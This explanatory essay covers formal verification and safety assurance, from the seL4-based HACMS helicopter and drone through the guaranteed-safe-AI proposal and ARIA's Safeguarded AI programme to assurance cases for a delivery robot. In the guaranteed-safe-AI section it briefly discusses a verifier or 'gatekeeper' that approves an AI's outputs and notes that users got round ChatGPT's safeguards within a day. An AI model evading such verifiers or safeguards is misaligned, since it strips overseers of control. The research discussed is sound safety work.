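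Each vehicle has a flight computer, which steers it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter. They first ran the mission computer's old software unchanged inside a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split the software into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones, including communications and encryption. They left the camera software on an ordinary Linux system, which they expected to have vulnerabilities. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the flight computer's code was generated from special-purpose languages, as were statements for the engineers to prove. The drone's flight computer also ran a second verified operating system, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

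The central proof shows that seL4's 10,000 lines of code behave as their specification requires. On one family of processors it extends to the machine code, so a compiler error cannot undermine it there. A further theorem, called integrity, limits what a program can change. Let *W* be the memory locations that the access rules allow the camera's part of the system to change, and *m*(*a*) the contents of location *a*. In simplified form,

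$$m_{\text{after}}(a) = m_{\text{before}}(a) \quad\text{for every } a \notin W \text{ and every program in the camera's part.}$$

"Every program" includes malicious programs that nobody has written yet. Another theorem shows that no part of the system can gain more rights than the access rules give it. The software that set up the isolated parts also generated a proof that these rules matched the engineers' diagram of which parts may communicate.

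DARPA's attackers then tried again with all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and complete control of the Linux system that ran the camera. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board. On the drone, the attackers might still have interrupted the camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), but they could not reach the flight controls.

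The proofs support a much narrower claim than "unhackable", which is what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the rebuilt drone's software. The magazine also reports that hackers at the DEF CON security conference failed to break into the drone. In their description of the drone, Klein and colleagues exclude attacks that jam the radio or flood it with messages, and they assume that the encryption is correct and that nobody can guess the key. The engineers wrote the helicopter's encryption software in a language that rules out many software crashes, but they did not prove that the encryption software works correctly. They verified a precise model of the program that sets up the system at start-up, but not the program's code.

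Fisher, who managed the programme, says its researchers proved several security properties of the whole system, including memory safety. Klein and colleagues are more cautious, saying the step from the theorems about seL4 to the security of the whole vehicle remained informal. The flight tests are useful evidence about that step, but they show only that particular attackers failed.

### Which unknown attacks a proof removes

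The integrity theorem holds for every program in the camera's part, so it covers Linux vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered, and nobody had to predict which one an attacker would use against the helicopter. More generally, as long as its assumptions hold, a proof rules out every attack that could succeed only by making the verified part violate a proved property. No amount of testing could rule out this large class of attacks.

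A proof does not stop an attacker from sending false information through a permitted channel. The helicopter's camera system was allowed to send data to the mission-management software. According to Aviation Today, the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. An attacker who controls the camera could supply false coordinates without changing any protected memory. Klein and colleagues therefore stress that the receiving software must check the data.

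That is much harder for a vehicle that depends on its camera. Isolation could stop a hijacked vision program from rewriting the delivery robot's braking software, but not from reporting a red light as green. In Tallinn, the robot's software misread the signal without any attacker. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise describes a type of drone attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

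A proof also doesn't rule out attacks that exploit something missing from the model. In the cases above, the missing part was the packet number, elapsed time or a limit on memory. Checking the same theorem further by computer would not have prevented these attacks, because the theorem was true.

An attacker can also search a proof's list of assumptions for the easiest one to break. Defenders can use the same list to decide what to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unverified parts, mainly where they meet the verified code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

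An assumption that nobody has written down is likely to go untested. The 2005 analysis of WPA2 could have stated that a device installs each key only once, and a programmer could then have tested this by sending message 3 of the handshake twice, as Vanhoef did twelve years later.

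## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

The proofs about WPA2 and seL4 cover a protocol and a kernel, and an attacker can get round them through anything their models leave out. Some AI researchers propose a much more ambitious kind of proof, which would cover an AI system together with the part of the world it affects. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that this is the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of such approaches with three parts:

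- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and which other people can check.

In a simple form, the certificate establishes that

$$\Pr_w[\text{the system violates } S] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

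Here 𝒲 is a set of world models, *S* is the specification and ε is the largest acceptable risk. The delivery robot's calculation has this form. Its 𝒲 contains every combination of speed, delay, braking and position error within the stated bounds, *S* is "stay less than 10 m from the start", and the arithmetic that gives 9.8 m is a certificate with ε = 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for systems whose effects are much harder to calculate. One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. A proof with a world model can be about outcomes, such as whether anyone falls ill, whereas a certificate for an image classifier only relates its label to the pixels.

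Nobody has to understand the AI system itself if the verifier must approve each output before it takes effect. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. The verified checker in Sha's sorting example similarly checks the output of an untrusted sorting program.

The main argument for proving safety is that testing can miss dangerous behaviour, especially when an opponent is looking for it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

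### Weak and strong versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, which a machine may learn and experts may audit | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
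| Specification (levels 0–7) | None, human judges' impressions, or ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or formal rules with learned or AI-written parts | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties, or everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or increasingly thorough tests | Tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever | A known bound on what the tests have left uncovered, a proven bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

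Under the proposal, only the top three verifier levels are strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. People don't have to read the proof itself, since they can trust a program of a few hundred lines to check it.

A system can model different things at different levels, such as its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. But a high level for one part can't make up for a low level in another. If the world model is a trained simulator that wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, even a perfect proof relative to that simulator will show that the chemical is safe.

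The case for the proposal therefore depends on four premises:

1. People can specify the harm they want to prevent.
2. They can build a world model that is accurate enough, or cautious enough, to include what will really happen.
3. Someone can find a proof for a system that is capable enough to be useful.
4. The deployed system matches the one in the proof.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is very hard to formalise, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can specify something easier to measure, but a capable system may satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. For example, a hospital's AI that must keep readmissions low could do so by discouraging sick patients from coming back. Learning the specification from people's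 choices is also difficult, because even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences.

They reply partly by suggesting that work begin with narrow requirements, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. A requirement can also be easier to state for a whole system than for one of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

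Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't provide a specification for the chatbot. Writing one is plausible for the DNA synthesiser with a fixed list of pathogens, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

### Modelling the physical world

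Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification needs a complete set of rules to deduce from, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the model of human biology some proposals rely on would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

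*On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises a different worry by quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof based on current physics would still be relevant after physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to infer from data. Dickson's point about initial conditions is therefore harder to answer than Goertzel's.

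Their main reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, like an overestimated reachable set. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose the delivery robot must be standing still before any pedestrian can reach it. At full speed it needs 1.5 s and 2 m to stop. If pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, they cover 3 m in that time, so the robot needs 5 m of clear space. If the model also includes people sprinting at 6 m/s, the robot needs 11 m. It also can't move at all while anyone is within 3 m, because a sprinter could cover that distance during the robot's half-second reaction time. The larger set makes the guarantee more credible, but a robot that satisfies it would be useless on a busy pavement.

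Engineers can also include the model's own unreliability in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, a system that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, this gives 96 percent for an hour but only 42 percent for a day. Reaching 99 percent for a year would require an ε of about one in 31 billion. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 300 years of driving without a model error to support that figure. A fleet of 1,000 robots could drive that much in four months, but the result would be valid only if errors arose at random and someone noticed every one.

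Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An AI system's knowledge may be spread through a network that nobody can turn into an auditable model. The system also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that could go wrong. And a system can do great damage by accident because its world model is inaccurate.

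### Attacks that use something the model lacks

As with the WPA2 proof, the certificate remains valid but doesn't cover attacks that exploit something outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In one such attack, known as Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. A proof that a program can't change protected memory usually assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it.

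A larger set of models can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the set includes their effects. Suppose engineers add models in which any bit next to a heavily used row of memory may flip. The verifier can then no longer certify the design, so the engineers have to add error correction or keep untrusted programs away from important rows. They don't need to know why the bits flip or who will exploit this. But they would have had no reason to add these models if nobody had suspected that reading memory could change its contents.

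Assigning probabilities to the models helps less. If engineers assign 99 percent to one model and 1 percent to another, a third model that resembles neither gets no probability. The error rate ε, like a count of failure-free miles, is a poor measure of safety against an attacker who can recreate a rare situation at will. Against such an attacker, engineers need Knightian uncertainty, in which they list possibilities without assigning probabilities and require the proof to hold for all of them.

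The strongest world-model level avoids the problem by using no model. For instance, a proof that a control program never commands a speed above 2 m/s can hold for all inputs, and so in any world. But a guarantee to "never hit anyone" can't hold in every possible world, since the brakes fail in some. Even the speed guarantee holds only if the processor runs the program correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose protections in addition to the proof. Hardware would detect tampering and erase its secret keys. Monitors would check whether the world model still fits what the system observes, and a backup would take over if it doesn't. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. These measures would catch some unexpected events, such as weakened brakes, but not the attacker who subtracts 2 m from every position reading,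 because those readings fit the robot's model perfectly. A time limit also doesn't prevent attacks that happen before it expires.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024, finding the proof looked like one of the largest obstacles. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees of even simple software properties took a great deal of specialised labour, and they hoped that AI could do much of it. AI has since taken over a remarkable amount of this work, mostly in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

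In a talk in May 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell)) = d$$

for every compression level ℓ and every file *d* smaller than about a gigabyte. Later in the year, Anthropic used AI to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years, and according to SiliconANGLE it took 11 days.

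On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days later, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, with about 76,000 lines. Both versions passed every check.

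Mathematicians can spend years on a long proof, but one independent checker accepted all 17 million lines of this one in under 28 minutes, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using several checkers also protects against mistakes in any one of them, which matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers that accepted this proof come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

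This is strong evidence that AI can find long and difficult proofs, so verifying ordinary software should become much easier. It is weaker evidence that AI can verify large neural networks, because a network may not have the property its makers want to prove, in which case no proof exists. One alternative is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes researchers doing this with a small network that had learned to add, then proving the code correct for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has done it for a network that drives a car or writes an essay.

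Alpöge and Claude also didn't have to work out what to prove. People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Stoll, describes, and experts had checked the statement carefully. Getting a statement right can be difficult even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that no natural numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

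The zlib theorem shows that a correct proof can leave a program's usefulness unproven. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, without compressing anything. The evidence that the AI's version is a useful compressor comes from zlib's ordinary tests, which it also passed.

A mathematical proof does not supply a model of the world either. The definition of a prime number determines which numbers are prime, so nobody has to measure them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company wrote its results fully in Lean. Those results are about the equations, and only experiments can show how closely the water in a particular pipe follows them.

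### Matching the proof to the deployed system

A certificate is useful to a regulator or customer only if it applies to the system in front of them. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, writes in its 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that people who didn't produce the proof need good reason to believe it is about this system and not another. The delivery robot whose technician installed the wrong braking threshold would not meet this requirement.

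For software, the problem looks solvable, because people can compare the installed program with the verified one bit by bit. The Lean community used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such checks to hardware by building systems from simple verified components, including sensors and processors. Ammann considers cryptographic methods promising for proving things about a system without revealing its secrets, but says they need more work. A physical machine also changes after inspection as its brakes wear and its lenses get scratched, so someone has to keep checking that it still fits its model.

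Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those carefully.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 proposal, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

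In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its plan that would have developed specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs, and it later moved the £18 million for that work to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director, and the programme considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely and was concentrating on making society more resilient.

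Most of the funded work that ARIA describes is still groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists university teams and independent researchers developing mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Some of these projects have finished. Other teams are building the tools or studying who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. In May 2026, Ammann said the programme still had to produce convincing demonstrations on important systems before it ended.

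ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The choice also makes the world model much easier to build. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The specification could require the firewall to pass only messages signed with certain keys. The model would have to cover the messages and the computer that handles them, but not the power grid. Such a firewall could stop attacks that nobody has invented yet if they rely on unsigned messages, but it would still pass a false order from an attacker who had stolen a key.

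## Stating an overall safety claim and revising it

A verified firewall can protect a power grid against unsigned messages, but someone still has to decide whether the whole grid is safe enough to run. The delivery robot's engineers face the same decision, with proofs, test records and monitors that rest on different assumptions. An assurance case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

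### A small case for the delivery robot

An assurance case has a top claim, such as "the robot stays out of the road". Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict version of the method, called Assurance 2.0, in which each step also has a side-claim stating why the sub-claims are enough. If engineers argue hazard by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that they have listed every hazard.

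Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what the evidence measures from what engineers want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

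A case for the robot might combine a proof, a test record and a monitor:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The control program stops the robot by 9.8 m | Proof: the stopping calculation | The true position never exceeds the reading by more than 0.3 m |
| Full braking slows the robot by at least 2 m/s every second, except on at most 1 stop in 1,000 | Test record: 3,000 stops without a failure | The pavement grips as well as the test pavement |
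| The robot stops by 9.5 m even if the position reading is false | Monitor: a sensor under the chassis detects a metal strip in the pavement at 7.5 m and applies the brakes directly | The strip is in place and the sensor detects it |

The monitor's figure comes from the same calculation without the position error: 7.5 + 1 + 1 = 9.5 m. Either the control program or the monitor is enough to keep the robot out of the road, but both depend on the brakes working. A full case would also cover the other assumptions, such as the robot's top speed, but this example assumes the engineers have settled those.

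### Why confidence does not simply multiply or add

Suppose the engineers are 98 percent confident that the position assumption will hold for the next month, 99 percent confident in the grip, and 95 percent confident in the strip. Multiplying the three figures gives 92 percent. Without the strip sensor, it would give 97 percent, so this method makes the robot look less safe with a backup than without one. Adding up the doubts (2 + 1 + 5 = 8 percent) has the same problem.

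The robot needs only the grip assumption and one of the other two to hold. If the assumptions are independent, the position and strip assumptions both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The engineers can then be 0.99 × 0.999 = 98.9 percent confident. But roadworks might remove the strip and disturb the position readings at the same time. If the engineers know nothing about how the failures overlap, they can claim only 97 percent, the same as without the strip sensor.

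Better position sensing or a better strip can't raise the confidence above 99 percent, because both rely on the grip. For any shared assumption *A*,

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(A)\,P(\text{safe}\mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(\text{safe}\mid\text{not }A).$$

Suppose *A* holds with probability 0.99 and a perfect proof shows that the robot is always safe when it does. The first term is then 0.99. If nothing is known about what happens when *A* fails, the second term could be zero, so the guaranteed chance of safety cannot exceed 0.99. More proofs that rely on *A* would not raise this limit. The robot may be safer than that, but to guarantee a higher chance, the engineers must either make *A* more certain or learn something about the case where it fails. For example, a barrier that stops nine in ten sliding robots would raise the guaranteed chance to 0.999.

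Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend their own earlier methods, which multiplied confidences or added doubts, for general use. Their new method chooses the calculation according to how the sub-claims support the parent claim. With sub-claims at 90, 85 and 80 percent, the results differ enormously:

| How the sub-claims support the parent claim | Confidence in the parent claim |
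|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts may overlap in any way | 55% |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before (89% and 95% for the second and third, if the earlier ones hold) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the hazards | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 99.7% |

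Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 other methods and found implausible results from all of them. With one method, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, yet confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

The new method can also understate confidence if it is not used carefully. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95 percent confident in a claim because of testing and 90 percent confident because of a separate analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. But the engineers are only 90 percent sure that the two are diverse and independent enough, and multiplying by this gives 89.5 percent, which is less than testing alone provided. The multiplication gives the evidence no weight if the two are not independent, although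 the test results would still count.

### Defeaters and remaining doubt

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a log that shows the robot in the road. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim, as would the discovery that all 3,000 test stops took place in summer.

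In Assurance 2.0, engineers record each defeater in the case and investigate it. There are three possible outcomes:

- They refute it. Someone suspects that the strip sensor shares a power supply with the position sensor, and an inspection shows that it doesn't. The engineers keep the record for later reviewers with the same suspicion.
- They confirm it. A child could pick up the robot at 3 m and put it down at 9 m, beyond the strip. If the robot works out its position by counting wheel turns, neither signal would stop it in time. The engineers have to change the robot, perhaps by making it stop whenever its wheels leave the ground, and then show that the defeater no longer applies.
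- They accept it as a residual doubt, after showing that the risk is small enough even if they have misjudged it.

A confirmed defeater usually makes a claim unsupported, not false, since a robot on wet leaves might still stop in time. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by their risk. Engineers must remove or reduce any single doubt that poses a significant risk. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up. For instance, it might be acceptable for a person to dismiss ten warnings from a code-checking tool as harmless, but not a hundred. Negligible doubts are too trivial to matter even in large numbers.

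Engineers calculate confidence only after they have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. Otherwise, averaging could hide one very weak sub-claim among 19 strong ones.

The standard for accepting a case is that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is very demanding, and Bloomfield and Rushby assume that developers understand almost completely how the system works. This assumption is more realistic for conventional flight-control software than for a robot that recognises traffic lights with a neural network.

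### Do assurance cases favour confirming evidence?

Critics object that people who write an assurance case usually want approval for their system, so they look for evidence in its favour. Some supporting evidence exists for almost any claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) answers this objection by recommending that developers search for defeaters and build countercases, which argue for the opposite of what the developers hope to show.

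Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring how well the evidence separates a claim *C* from its negation. One measure, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\text{not }C)}.$$

If the evidence *E* is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the result is zero. The robot's 3,000 summer stops would have gone equally well whether or not it can stop on wet leaves, so they are not evidence about that ability.

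Even relevant tests can be weak evidence. In an example with invented figures, Bloomfield and Rushby give a correct program a 98.5 percent chance of passing its tests and a faulty one a 33 percent chance. Passing therefore only triples the odds that the program is correct. One reason is that the procedure for judging the results is unreliable. Checking beforehand that the specification is clear enough to test raises the factor from three to about 7.5.

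These techniques let developers challenge their own case, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce bias. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of a defeater-based method on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but say the best ways to find and manage defeaters need more evaluation. Developers who overlook a hazard may also overlook the corresponding defeater.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that the lack of systematic records of how developers find and resolve defeaters makes it possible to game audits and project false confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one measure of confidence, the share of defeaters that have been resolved. A developer could raise this from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20 by adding and resolving ten trivial defeaters, even if the two left unresolved are serious. An independent reviewer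 who can add defeaters and gains nothing from approval is a better safeguard than a high share of resolved defeaters.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that can arise even when no part is faulty, such as when a system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. The Tallinn robot's misreading of a red light was a hazard of this kind, although the standard is for road vehicles.

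Under the standard, developers evaluate known hazardous scenarios directly and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as showing that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet other unsafe scenarios.

Like other statistical guarantees, such a claim holds only if future driving resembles past driving, and it does not cover new hazards that someone creates on purpose. The ISO standard excludes cybersecurity threats. Its 2022 edition added a section on activities after release, when vehicles may meet scenarios that their developers missed.

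UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is built around the assurance case, which it calls a safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the case must show that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Developers also use measurements called safety performance indicators to test whether the case still holds once the product is in use. UL reports that the third edition defines one preferred form of indicator more precisely.

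For the robot, one indicator could be how often its position reading is wrong by more than 0.3 m when it crosses the strip. A rise could reveal a new hazard before anyone knows its cause. But an indicator can reveal only hazards that affect what it measures, so this one would not reveal a misread traffic light.

### What changes when there is an attacker

The engineers' 2 percent doubt about the position reading accounts for accidental errors. An attacker who can falsify the reading can make the position assumption fail at any time. Only the strip then protects the robot, and the engineers' confidence falls from 98.9 percent to 0.95 × 0.99 = 94 percent. If the attacker can also remove the strip, the case provides no guarantee.

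Evidence about security also ages, even if nobody changes the system. Researchers recorded far more software vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025.

Many of these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them. In January, the robot's engineers could truthfully write that its software had no known vulnerabilities, and by November the same software might have 50. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be about 39 percent. Real attacks are less regular, because attackers choose their targets and value a flaw that gives control of a whole fleet more than an average one. They can also use flaws that nobody has recorded.

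A correct proof remains correct, but a new attack may show that one of its assumptions is false. NIST's advice to keep updating the guards on language models therefore also applies to the evidence in an assurance case.

### Revising the claim in operation

Some of the robot's assumptions are easy to monitor. When the robot crosses the strip, its true position is 7.5 m, so a reading below 7.2 m violates the position assumption. The robot can also measure its braking each time it makes a full stop elsewhere on its route.

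Suppose that in November a robot slows by only 1 m/s every second on wet leaves. The operator withdraws the claim and takes the robots off the route. The engineers rerun the calculation with the weaker braking and get a stopping point of 10.8 m, which is in the road. They then lower the top speed to 1.5 m/s:

$$7.5 + 0.3 + 0.5\times1.5 + \frac{1.5^2}{2\times1} \approx 9.7 < 10.$$

The proof works again, but the test record doesn't yet support it. The engineers need new tests on wet leaves to show that braking reduces speed by at least 1 m/s every second.

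In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose partly automating this process by attaching monitors to the claims in an assurance case. If a monitored assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 95 percent, the software reopens the claim. After a change to the system, engineers work out which claims it affects, rerun the relevant proofs and close the claims only when they have new evidence. So far, the researchers have implemented only the pre-deployment part, which rewrites sections of the argument when verification results change. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store.

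A robot can also rerun a check during a mission. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, simulated an underwater robot that cleans the chains of floating wind turbines. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot checks which plans keep the probability of catastrophic damage below 5 percent and leave enough energy to finish. At the third chain, all eight plans passed before the first attempt, seven passed after that attempt failed and used some energy, and five passed after a second failure. The robot succeeded on its third attempt.

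In 2026, Vázquez and colleagues tested a simulated ship that updates its model as well as its plan. If the calculated probability of a near-collision rises above 95 percent, a very weak limit, the method finds the most dangerous situation, makes the ship stop there, and repeats the calculation. It can block up to four situations.

Vázquez and colleagues imitated unfamiliar conditions by randomly changing the model's probabilities. In six of the 20 variants, the method could not restore compliance, and an operator would have had to withdraw the safety claim. The calculated probability rose above 99.9 percent in the three failures they list, but also in two of the successes, where blocking one or two situations restored compliance. The size of a violation therefore did not determine whether the ship could recover.

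Withdrawal also has to happen quickly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which a developer claims it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of cyberattack within one day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidence in these steps was 48, 81 and 56 percent. Each figure assumes that the previous step has succeeded, so it is correct here to multiply them, which gives an overall confidence of only 22 percent.

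A safety claim covering a short period is easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new type of aircraft initially needs assurance only for its first few months and first few aeroplanes. Experience from that period can then support a claim covering a longer period through conservative Bayesian inference. An operator of delivery robots could likewise start with a one-month claim and renew it.

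### What a usable claim must state

A reader can judge an overall safety claim only if it states six things. For the original robot, with its top speed of 2 m/s, they might be:

| Item | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Property | The robot stays less than 10 m from its starting point |
| Conditions | This pavement for the next month, without leaves or ice; a top speed of 2 m/s; the strip in place |
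| Permitted attacker | Can falsify every position reading, but cannot reach the brakes, the strip or the strip sensor |
| Confidence | 94 percent that the necessary assumptions hold under this attack, and 98.9 percent without an attack if they are independent. If they hold, at most 1 approach in 1,000 ends in the road, which the tests support with 95 percent confidence |
| Remaining doubt | The pavement may be more slippery than the test pavement, and one event may disable both the strip and the position reading |
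| Grounds for withdrawal | A reading below 7.2 m at the strip, braking weaker than 2 m/s every second, a damaged strip, a new attack on the strip sensor, or a software change that the engineers have not yet checked |

A city could reasonably decide that 94 percent is too low and require a barrier at the kerb before it lets the robot operate.
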